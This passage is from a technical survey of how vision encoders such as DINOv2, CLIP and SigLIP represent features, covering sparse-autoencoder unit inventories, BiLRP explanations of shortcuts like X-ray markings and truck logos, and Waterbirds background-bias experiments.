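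Thasarathan and colleagues then counted how often each unit fired for each model on new ImageNet images. They summarised the counts as an entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 3, where pᵢ is the share of the unit's firings that came from model i. The entropy is 1 if all three models have equal shares, 0.63 if two models split the firings equally, and 0 if only one model activates the unit. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 units were at the top of this scale. Another large group was around 0.6, as expected for units shared by two models, and only a few units were below 0.2.

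A unit can fire equally often for all three models without firing on the same patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how many of a unit's firings coincided in all three. For roughly the hundred units that contributed most to the reconstructions, more than half of the firings coincided. The average share was lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the supervised transformer and 34% for SigLIP, so DINOv2 has somewhat less in common with the other two than they have with each other.

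The method favours shared units because only a few units can be active at a time, and a unit useful for all three models lowers three terms of the loss, while one useful only for DINOv2 lowers one. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. The units also explained only part of the variance in each model's representations (77% for DINOv2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the supervised model), and a feature in the unexplained remainder would not appear in the inventory.

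### Units that fired for one model

The units that fired only for DINOv2 mostly responded to spatial features. These included lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes viewed from the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, ground sloping uphill, the top faces of boxes and the rims of domes. The units that fired only for SigLIP responded to both a thing and its written form. One fired for star shapes and for the word "star" or some of its letters, and another for musical instruments and printed notes. The autoencoder received no input from SigLIP's text encoder, so the link between word and thing must already exist in the image encoder.

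Thasarathan and colleagues searched only DINOv2 and SigLIP for units specific to one model, so they list none for the supervised transformer. They report that 38% of the shared dictionary's directions for the supervised transformer had a close match in an autoencoder trained on that model alone, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP.

They attribute DINOv2's spatial units to its training, which matches different crops of an image and predicts hidden patches. That is plausible, but the three models were trained on different images as well as with different losses, so the images could also explain the difference. The evidence about written words is stronger, because Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between CLIP and DINO after training both on the same images. I know of no equally controlled comparison for perspective.

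The other two models may have a feature even if its unit fires only for DINOv2. The supervised transformer might spread information about perspective over several units, or the information might be in the 41% of its variance that the units don't capture. Fitting a linear probe for the position of the vanishing point to each model would be a better test of this than the inventory.

### Single dimensions in DINOv2 and a supervised transformer

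Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, skip the autoencoder and look at the 768 numbers of the final representation one at a time. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they recorded only whether each number was positive or negative. They then asked how well that sign alone separates one of 12 broad classes, such as primates or furniture, from everything else. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a random member of the class ranks above a random non-member, with ties counted as half. For a sign it equals

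AUC = (1 + |p₊ − p₋|) / 2

where p₊ is the share of class members with a positive value and p₋ the share of other images with one. If a dimension is positive for 90% of primates and 40% of other images, its AUC is 0.75.

In DINOv2, 9 of the 12 classes had at least one dimension with an AUC above 0.70, compared with 11 in a supervised transformer of the same size. The paper's text gives the median number of such dimensions per class as 5 for DINOv2 and 12 for the supervised model, but the counts in its table give medians of 3.5 and 13. The supervised model's median is higher either way. For primates, DINOv2 had 30 such dimensions and the supervised model had 107.

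Some of these dimensions probably passed 0.70 by chance. The flower class had only 11 images, and in a random group of that size, up to about nine of the 768 dimensions would pass. DINOv2 had exactly nine for flowers. The primate class had 18 images, and almost no dimensions would pass in a random group that large, so chance doesn't explain the large counts for primates.

Much of the gap disappears when a classifier can combine dimensions. The signs of 50 chosen dimensions separated animals from other things with an AUC of 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the supervised model. Logistic regression, a linear probe, gave 0.931 and 0.978. One layer earlier, each of the 12 classes had a dimension that scored above 0.70 in both models. DINOv2 therefore encodes these classes fairly well but spreads them over more dimensions. Rotating a representation can change the score of every individual dimension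 without changing a linear probe's accuracy, so a low score on a single dimension doesn't show that the feature is missing.

The two models differ in training data as well as training objective, although Nalagatla and colleagues write that they differ only in objective. DINOv2 learned from 142 million curated images, and the supervised transformer learned from ImageNet. The test images and the 12 classes also come from ImageNet, so the supervised model had already trained on finer versions of the test's class labels. A DINO model trained on ImageNet would be a better comparison.

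### Whether similarity carries over to other images

All these inventories use ImageNet pictures, and a comparison between two models can change with the pictures. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the lists of CKA values for each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other, even if all the values shift.

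The correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest for pairs of self-supervised models and lowest for pairs in which one model had learned from captions and the other from labels. Architecture made little difference, and model size mattered less than the training objective. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to certain categories, making it less predictable on images outside them.

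They also offer other explanations. They took the self-supervised representations from a layer that may be further from the model's training task. Self-supervised methods are also more varied, and I expect this alone to raise the correlation. If some pairs of models have a CKA of 0.2 and others 0.9, small changes won't alter their order, but they can easily reorder pairs that all fall between 0.80 and 0.85. Image-text models were the most similar to one another. The effects of objective and data are also hard to separate, because only image-text models used the very largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, was supervised.

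Similarities between encoders measured on aircraft, retinal scans and tissue slides were poorly related to those measured on most other datasets. These datasets matter most for an audit, because two encoders that represent ImageNet images similarly may represent medical images differently.

### Which units a task draws on

So far the units tell us only what a model encodes. To connect them with use, one needs a readout. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 units on DINOv2, with eight active per patch on average, and examined linear readouts for three tasks. If the autoencoder approximates the representation as a sum of unit directions d, each scaled by its activation z, the score from a readout with weights w is approximately

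score ≈ Σ z·(d·w)

Fel, Wang and colleagues ranked the units by their average activation multiplied by d·w. Here d is the direction of change, and d·w plays the same part as w·v in the waterbird example.

The three tasks used largely different units. Classification used a wide range of them. For segmentation, the 50 most important units all fired along the outlines of objects. Depth estimation used units for perspective lines, shadows and sudden changes in fine detail. Perspective was among the features that Thasarathan and colleagues found only in DINOv2, and the depth readout uses it. The three tasks share the same encoder, so these differences come from the readouts.

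Fel, Wang and colleagues also found a type of unit used in classification that could mislead an auditor. For several classes, including rabbits, one of the three most important units fired everywhere in the picture except on the animal. When they masked the rabbit, the unit stopped firing, so it signals that there is a rabbit elsewhere in the picture. A heat map would make the classifier seem to rely on the background, because it shows the patches where the unit is active. They had to change the image to find that the information came from other patches.

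Ranking units by their average contribution can miss rare shortcuts. Suppose one unit responds to a watermark that appears on 1% of images, and adds 5 to the score each time. Its average contribution is 0.05, so it ranks below a harmless unit that adds 0.2 on half of all images and averages 0.10. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts should also rank units by their largest contributions.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

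Retraining the autoencoder changes many of its units. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) retrained an ordinary TopK autoencoder on the same DINOv2 data with new random seeds. The similarity between the resulting dictionaries was only around 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. The dictionaries agreed much better when they built each unit's direction as a weighted average of real representations. The 32,000-unit dictionary uses this method.

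*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the remedy had been tested unfairly, because all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary and so agreed perfectly before training began. When each run had its own random start, two archetypal dictionaries ended up an average distance of 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for two ordinary ones. These figures come from a small language model, so the numbers for DINOv2 may differ, but the problem of the shared start applies to both. The units in the 32,000-unit dictionary may still be meaningful, but their stability isn't good evidence that they are.

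The type of autoencoder matters at least as much as the seed. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer. For each of a selection of units, a language model read captions of the patches in five strongly activating images and guessed what the unit stood for. It then used this guess to predict the unit's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Averaged over three datasets, the results were:

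| Type of autoencoder | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

SigLIP has the most predictable units with a standard autoencoder and the least predictable with matching pursuit, which picks units one after another. Comparisons of the encoders using one type of autoencoder can therefore contradict those using another. The results in the TopK row are probably worse than TopK would generally give, because about a fifth of all units were active at once, far more than usual.

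All of these autoencoders explained at least 89% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that people can understand the units. Several other common quality measures also did not agree with this score or with one another. The score can wrongly rate a sensible unit as unpredictable if its caption is vague. The check against human judgement used 16 people and 14 images, and the correlation of 0.62 could plausibly be as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.87.

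### Tests against concepts that people named

There is better evidence that at least some units match real categories. Olson and colleagues looked for units in DINOv2 that respond to every ImageNet class in one category of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and to no other classes. Of the 491,520 units across all layers, 479 passed this very strict test, or about one in a thousand, including units for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Among an equal number of random directions, six passed.

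Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested sparse autoencoder units by editing images. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2, and for each annotated property of a bird, such as a spotted breast, they found up to three units that best matched the annotations. They then used an image generator to change only that property in photographs, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. Their score rises when the units for "spotted" switch on and the units for "solid" switch off. For a second set of image pairs, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from a street scene.

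Autoencoders with random weights scored close to zero on this test, and trained ones scored clearly higher. By contrast, a popular measure of whether each unit stands for one thing barely distinguished the two. Even so, the trained units matched the annotations much less well than linear probes on the same representations did. A probe is therefore the better first tool for an auditor who already knows which property to look for, and an autoencoder is better suited to finding properties nobody has thought of.

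On CLIP's representations of birds, TopK autoencoders matched the annotations better as their dictionaries grew to 2,048 units, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a unit that happens to correlate with spotted breasts in the dataset, perhaps because it responds to the species or the habitat. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size for this reason. An auditor could also use their edited pairs to measure how much a finished product relies on a property.

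## Text, people and X-ray markings in encoders trained without class labels

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines why an encoder represents two images as similar, before anyone has trained a classifier on it. Researchers studying which of DINOv2's features matter, by contrast, needed a task such as segmentation, or a list of properties to check. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its owner, and the name now describes models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. If an encoder places two X-rays close together because both have writing in a corner, every classifier built on it may make the same mistake.

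The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025, but the figures below come from its 2024 preprint. The study also found that several detectors of factory defects depended on fine image noise and became less accurate when smoother resizing removed it.

### Splitting a similarity among pairs of regions

The study's main tool is BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues developed in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). It measures the similarity of two images as the dot product of their representations, then splits that number among pairs of regions, one from each image.

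BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits a single output of a network among the regions of one image. LRP works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's score among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every number in the representation, in both images. Let rₖ(i) be the part of the kth number that comes from region i of one image, and r′ₖ(j) the part that comes from region j of the other. The contribution of that pair of regions is

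R(i, j) = Σₖ rₖ(i) · r′ₖ(j)

Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 1). In both, the first number comes entirely from a written marking and the second entirely from the lungs. The similarity is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. The markings contribute 6 and the lungs contribute 1.

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so the correct explanation was the list of matching digits. BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet labels. In a video of a corner kick, part of the similarity between neighbouring frames came from the corner flag, which doesn't move, and not from the player. Similarity for the wrong reasons therefore isn't peculiar to training without labels. (According to the survey *Interpretable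 Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since extended BiLRP to text encoders.)

A BiLRP map doesn't show what a classifier will use. The score of a linear readout can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + constant

Φ is the encoder, and the weights αᵢ can be positive or negative. If markings are equally common in both classes, their contributions can cancel, and markings then don't affect the readout even if they account for most of every similarity. Like CKA, the dot product is also sensitive to scale, so a feature that contributes little to the similarity may still be easy to read out.

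### Markings on COVID-19 X-rays

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the first months of the pandemic, when few positive scans existed, Kauffmann and colleagues combined two collections. They took 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative because they predate the pandemic, and added a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative scans.

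A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans). It made no mistakes on the NIH scans, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it classified 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans (40%) as positive. With so few scans, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

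Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to examine pairs of positive scans and found that the similarity came from written markings. They also applied LRP to the classifier, which gives better evidence of the features it uses. Markings supported its positive predictions, and markings in the upper right corner supported its negative ones. The negative GitHub scans have their markings elsewhere, so they lacked this evidence for a negative prediction, and the classifier often labeled them positive. Erasing the markings and running the classifier again would have been a more direct test.

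The mix of scans would favour a shortcut under any kind of training. All 272 positive training scans came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the NIH. A rule that recognised only the source and called every GitHub scan positive would be right about every positive training scan and 94% of the negative ones. On the test set, it would be right about all 70 positive scans and 45 of the 70 negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. The real classifier's balanced accuracy was only 6.5 points higher.

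Kauffmann and colleagues did not train a supervised network on these scans, so their result doesn't show whether PubMedCLIP is worse than one. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, had made a similar comparison using markings they added themselves. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. Nine times out of ten, the symbols matched the patient's findings, and otherwise they stood for the findings the patient didn't have. They trained one ResNet-50 on labels and another to match the X-rays with the radiologists' reports, as CLIP matches images with captions. They then trained both further on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays.

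In the hardest test, Palepu and Beam put each symbol only on patients without the finding. The network trained on labels had an AUC of 0.012, meaning it ranked almost every patient without the finding above almost every patient with it. The network trained on reports had an AUC of 0.648.

Much of this gap may come from the readouts rather than the encoders. The label-trained network kept its old readout, which had learned to use the symbols, and training on unmarked X-rays did not penalize that use. The report-trained encoder received a new readout, trained only on X-rays without symbols. Before the extra training, the AUCs were 0.001 and 0.165, so both networks relied heavily on the symbols. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that training without class labels increases reliance on markings.

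### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues next compared four ResNet-50s, trained with CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and ImageNet labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins both match altered copies of an image, but SimCLR also pushes different images apart, while Barlow Twins keeps the numbers in the representation from duplicating one another. They trained two linear readouts on each encoder, one for the eight kinds of truck in ImageNet and another for 16 kinds of fish.

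Some of the garbage truck pictures in ImageNet have a written logo in the lower left corner. BiLRP traced the similarity between two such pictures to the logo for CLIP, and to the truck for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. For pictures of people holding up a coho, a kind of salmon, the similarity came from the faces for CLIP, from the bodies for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and mainly from the fish for the supervised network.

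To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues added a similar logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures in which an object detector found a person. They also limited the weight of each class so that species often photographed with people did not dominate the result.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
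| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck test is convincing, because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the picture alone. There were 400 pictures. The logo caused 18 additional errors for CLIP and two for the supervised network. Of all CLIP's errors on the pictures with logos, 55.1% were "garbage truck". For the other encoders the share was below 15%, about what one would expect if errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong classes. (A passage in the preprint's supplement gives accuracies on the original trucks that are 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than those in its table, without explaining the difference.)

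The fish test is harder to interpret because selecting pictures with people also changes whatever tends to appear with them, and the new class weights change the score too. All four encoders did worse on both groups than on the full set. Every picture belongs to one group or the other, so this could not happen without reweighting. Only Barlow Twins did worse with people than without them. SimCLR's readout may still use people, since a readout that does could fail both on a goldfish in someone's hand and on a coho alone. But the weighted set has an effective size of at most 160 pictures, so each accuracy could easily be off by three points, and SimCLR's drop was 3.6 points.

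When people were in the picture, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins fell into the six classes that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. These six classes include several long, silvery fish that are easy to confuse, which may be why even the supervised network's share is above half.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins still represented the fish, although the BiLRP maps might suggest otherwise. Their readouts chose the right one of 16 classes more than 80% of the time, which would be impossible from the presence of a person alone. The supervised encoder also represented people, since pictures with people lay close together in two-dimensional maps of every encoder's representations. The encoders therefore differ in how strongly they represent people relative to fish, and their readouts differ in how much they use these features. The supervised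 encoder had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained to tell these classes apart.

### Why crops favour people and captions favour text

SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two random crops of a picture, so a feature is useful to them only if it usually appears in both. If each crop is a square with sides 60% as long as the picture's, placed at random, every crop contains the centre of the picture. A point 5% in from the left and bottom edges appears in only one crop in 64, and in both crops of only one pair in 4,096. Real crops vary in size and shape, but they favour the centre in the same way. A person in the middle is therefore a reliable feature for matching crops, while a logo in the corner is nearly useless. If the person is enough to match the crops, training gives the model little incentive to learn a fish in the same picture as well, which is a case of feature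 suppression.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture often helps identify the right caption. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that 54.6% of the images in LAION-2B contain text, and that in about 60% of these the caption repeats at least one of the words exactly. These proportions may be higher than on the web in general, since CLIP's scores were used to select the pairs in LAION-2B. Painting over the text lowered CLIP's average score for how well picture and caption match from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. Faces can also help CLIP find the right caption, because captions often name the people in a picture.

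This also helps explain Palepu and Beam's results. Their radiologists wrote the reports without seeing the added symbols, so no report mentions one. The symbols could still help match X-rays with reports, but only by indicating the diagnosis. On the web, by contrast, a caption may contain the same words that appear in the picture.

### Whether the method or the data is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method. The best evidence is that the fish readout on the supervised network made different kinds of errors from the readouts on the two networks trained on crops, even though all three networks learned from ImageNet photographs.

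The argument is much weaker for CLIP, because it learned from web images that the other encoders never saw, and its supervision came from captions, which often repeat the text in the image. *Parrot Captions* also trained several CLIP models in the same way on different selections from LAION-2B. Those trained on captions that repeat the text in the image became good at spotting text, but lost most of their ability to classify pictures from the names of the classes. The choice of data also matters without captions, since Fan and colleagues improved Web-DINO's results on text and charts just by selecting different training images.

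Training with labels doesn't reliably keep writing in pictures from influencing a network either. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and tested 20 networks, nearly all trained with labels. In almost every network, some class scores changed so consistently that they could be used to detect Chinese characters in a picture. In GoogLeNet, an older network, this was true of up to 285 of the 1,000 classes. The known cause is that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry Chinese watermarks, although the effect appeared in other classes too, such as "monitor" and "broom". Kauffmann and colleagues also mention earlier work that found supervised networks relying on the garbage-truck logo.

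So the learning method seems to determine which regularities are worth learning, though a model can learn them only if they are in the data. Two small sets of ImageNet classes are too little evidence to say whether the method or the data matters more in general.

### Written words in newer encoders

Later tests mostly confirm that captions make encoders sensitive to writing. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, trained small classifiers on frozen encoders to recognise ten ImageNet classes. During training, they overlaid the name of the correct class on the pictures, which encouraged the classifiers to use the text. Then they overlaid wrong names:

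| Picture and overlaid word | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, with "husky" | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish, with "church" | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose these pairs because the words did a lot of damage, so a typical wrong word would probably do less. With 50 test pictures per class, the largest drop is 21 pictures. The text was equally useful for training each classifier, so the zero for DINOv2 suggests that the text was not easy to read from its final representation. DINOv2 also differs from the other two in its training data, so the missing captions may not fully explain the zero.

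Encoders trained without class labels can carry some information about text in images. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) compared CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised transformer layer by layer. All of them carried information about text in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it through the last layers. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) found that encoders trained on images alone did poorly at identifying a word written across an ImageNet picture.

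DINOv3 also learned without captions, but it appears to capture some of the meaning of written words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) showed encoders pictures of 1,561 words, names and invented words, and compared their representations with those of language models given the same words as text. For the two largest versions of DINOv3, 12% to 14% of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same as in the language models, against at most 5% for vision models with no detectable grasp of meaning. Some of the agreement comes from spelling, but apparently not all of it. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that DINOv2's resistance to misleading words extends to DINOv3, and should repeat the overlay test on the newer model.

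Shortcuts can also come from how an image was produced. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points to studies in which encoders for tissue slides represented the make of the scanner and how the laboratory prepared the sample. Differences in scanners and preparation reduced the accuracy of diagnoses based on the encoders.

### Repairing the encoder or the readout

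Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the channels in one of its early layers that responded most strongly to text. A channel is a map of where a particular pattern occurs in the picture.

| Channels removed | Original trucks | Trucks with added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

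Removing a single channel undid almost three quarters of the damage, and removing ten undid all of it. With 20 gone, the logo still had no effect on accuracy, but the classifier had become worse at recognising trucks. The number of channels to remove therefore needs testing on pictures with and without text. Kauffmann and colleagues report this repair only for trucks, not for PubMedCLIP, where it would matter more. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works, attributes PubMedCLIP's use of text to its origin in CLIP. That is likely, but the experiments don't separate what PubMedCLIP inherited from what it learned from radiology captions.

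Bykov and colleagues tried a similar removal at the output end of a supervised network, a frozen DenseNet-161 that passes its values to a new classifier. Leaving out the 0.5% of these values most sensitive to watermarks considerably reduced the classifier's sensitivity to Chinese characters, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly affect its accuracy.

Another option is to leave the encoder unchanged and retrain the readout. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) did this for a linear classifier on DINOv3 that tells freight cars from passenger cars. They took candidate features from a public sparse autoencoder, used an image generator to change one feature at a time, and counted only the edits that flipped the classifier's answer. They found that the classifier relied on graffiti, a known shortcut for freight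 cars, and on a new one, the view down the middle of a receding railway track. They then had the track marked as irrelevant and retrained the classifier with edited pictures. Average accuracy over the four combinations of car and track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, eliminating about a fifth of the errors.

Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the encoder, because otherwise every product built on it needs its own repair. But products need different information from the encoder. A company that uses CLIP to find street signs depends on the kind of information that misleads the truck classifier, so removing the channels that carry it could make the company's product worse.

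## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

Whether to repair an encoder or its readout depends on which of them causes the errors. The standard dataset for testing this with backgrounds is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, the background nearly always matches the bird:

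| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly (95.0%). In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the same rule is right half the time and has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Training from scratch on Waterbirds

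Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, argue that self-supervised training on such pictures favours the background, because augmentations make the bird unrecognisable more often than the background. A random crop from a picture of a heron beside a lake may contain only water, and the same crop could come from a picture of a landbird at that lake.

The effect on the loss follows from the spectral contrastive loss of the small linear model. In that model, two copies of one input shared every feature, so the loss rewarded all features equally. Suppose instead that augmentation can change which bird or background a view appears to show. For two matching views, let r be the probability that they agree on both bird and background, s that they agree only on the background, c that they agree only on the bird, and o that they agree on neither. Assume that all four combinations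 of bird and background are equally common.

If one output encodes the background as ±√a, the product of two matching outputs is a when the backgrounds agree and −a when they differ. On average it is a(r + s − c − o), so the loss is a² − 2a(r + s − c − o). This is lowest when a equals

background strength = r + s − c − o

and the same steps for the bird give

class strength = r + c − s − o

The lowest loss is minus the square of the strength. With r = 0.70, s = 0.20, c = 0.08 and o = 0.02, the background has a strength of 0.80 and the class 0.56, so encoding the background lowers the loss by 0.64 and encoding the class lowers it by only 0.31. An encoder with room for just one of them keeps the background. The two strengths differ by 2(s − c), so the background wins whenever augmentation destroys the bird more often than the background. (The letters here replace the paper's α and β, which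 swap meanings between two of its definitions.)

An encoder with enough outputs keeps both features, at different scales. The class becomes ±√0.56, or ±0.75, and the background ±√0.80, or ±0.89. A maximum-margin readout trained on labelled pictures in which bird and background always match has weights proportional to (0.75, 0.89). Its score for a waterbird on land is 0.56 − 0.80 = −0.24, so it misclassifies the bird. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a maximum-margin readout will follow the background. In this model, that is true only if bird and background match in every labelled picture. If the pictures include all four combinations of bird and background, the maximum-margin readout uses only the class and makes no mistakes.

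To check the assumption about augmentations, Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features to tell two groups of pictures apart, then tested them on augmented pictures. The error was 25.3% for groups that shared a background but not a bird type, 11.2% for groups that shared a bird type but not a background, and 7.8% for groups that shared neither. This order matches the prediction, but some of the errors could also occur on unaltered pictures, because two kinds of bird are harder to tell apart than a lake and a forest.

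Results with different crops support the assumption more directly. *A²* (2026) reports that a classifier on a small version of DINOv2 had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on centre crops of the Waterbirds pictures and 32.4% on random crops. The birds tend to be in the centre, so a random crop can easily miss them.

Hamidieh and colleagues then compared three kinds of training on five datasets that each contain a misleading feature. SimSiam, like SimCLR, matches two views of one image, but doesn't push different images apart. The team froze each encoder and trained a linear readout on data in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label.

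| Dataset and measure | SimCLR | SimSiam | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 47.5% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 43.8% | 48.3% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour and gender, worst group | 76.7% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Coloured digits, worst group | 81.7% | 80.7% | 94.9% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors, worst group | 45.5% | 42.3% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, worst group | 36.5% | 43.4% | 79.6% |

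Waterbirds is the only dataset on which the self-supervised encoders have the better worst-group accuracy. This is not an advantage, because random guessing would give about 50% in every group, and the self-supervised encoders come close to that by hardly distinguishing the birds. In a separate test on SimSiam's representation, a linear classifier had an error of 9.4% when distinguishing backgrounds and 44.9% when distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds on the same background. The supervised encoder carries more information about the bird, but the readout's errors on it are spread less evenly across the groups.

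Hamidieh and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the supervised encoder needed a label for every training picture and the others needed none. The labels were also those of the test task. The self-supervised methods had fewer than 5,000 pictures, which is very few for training without labels, and their augmentations left out colour distortion. SimCLR's inventors had found colour distortion necessary to stop a network from matching crops by colour. Lakes and forests differ greatly in colour, so this omission could account for much of the preference for backgrounds.

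Showing the encoder the same number of pictures from each group did not solve the problem. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 48.0% and 51.3%, depending on the balancing method, compared with 48.3% without balancing. On CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, it fell by 8 to 19 points. From the calculation above, we would expect little benefit, since it already assumes groups of equal size.

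Hamidieh and colleagues had more success with a change to the network. They passed one of the two views through a copy in which they had set the smallest weights of the last layers to zero. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 56.3% for SimSiam and 55.4% for SimCLR, which is still not much better than guessing. (The average accuracy they list for the changed SimSiam is 54.8%. No model can have an average below its worst group, so the two figures must come from different runs or contain an error.)

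### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Most of the difficulty disappears when the encoder is trained on a larger, more varied set of images. Hamidieh and colleagues trained only a linear readout for Waterbirds on ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with SimCLR, 79.3% with SimSiam and 84.3% with supervised pretraining. A CLIP encoder reached 81.1%. The SimCLR result is 35 points higher than after training on Waterbirds itself, although part of the gain may come from the larger network. The supervised encoder has an advantage here because ImageNet's labels distinguish many kinds of birds.

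In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on the background still encodes the bird. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, fine-tuned all its layers on different versions of Waterbirds, and tested it on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
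|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row saw no pictures during this training in which bird and background disagreed, and it did badly on such pictures. But when the background was removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The class scores on ordinary pictures were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as they would be if a linear readout added the two features.

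The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned during that training that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network in the second row. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting scenery rather than from a learned association.

If the encoder represents the bird, retraining only the final layer should be enough to make the classifier use it. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the final layer and froze the rest of the network. They drew an equal number of pictures from each of the four groups in the validation set, up to 133 per group, and fitted a logistic regression on the frozen features, with a penalty that favours zero weights. They repeated this with ten random selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose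 from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs background labels only for the small validation set.
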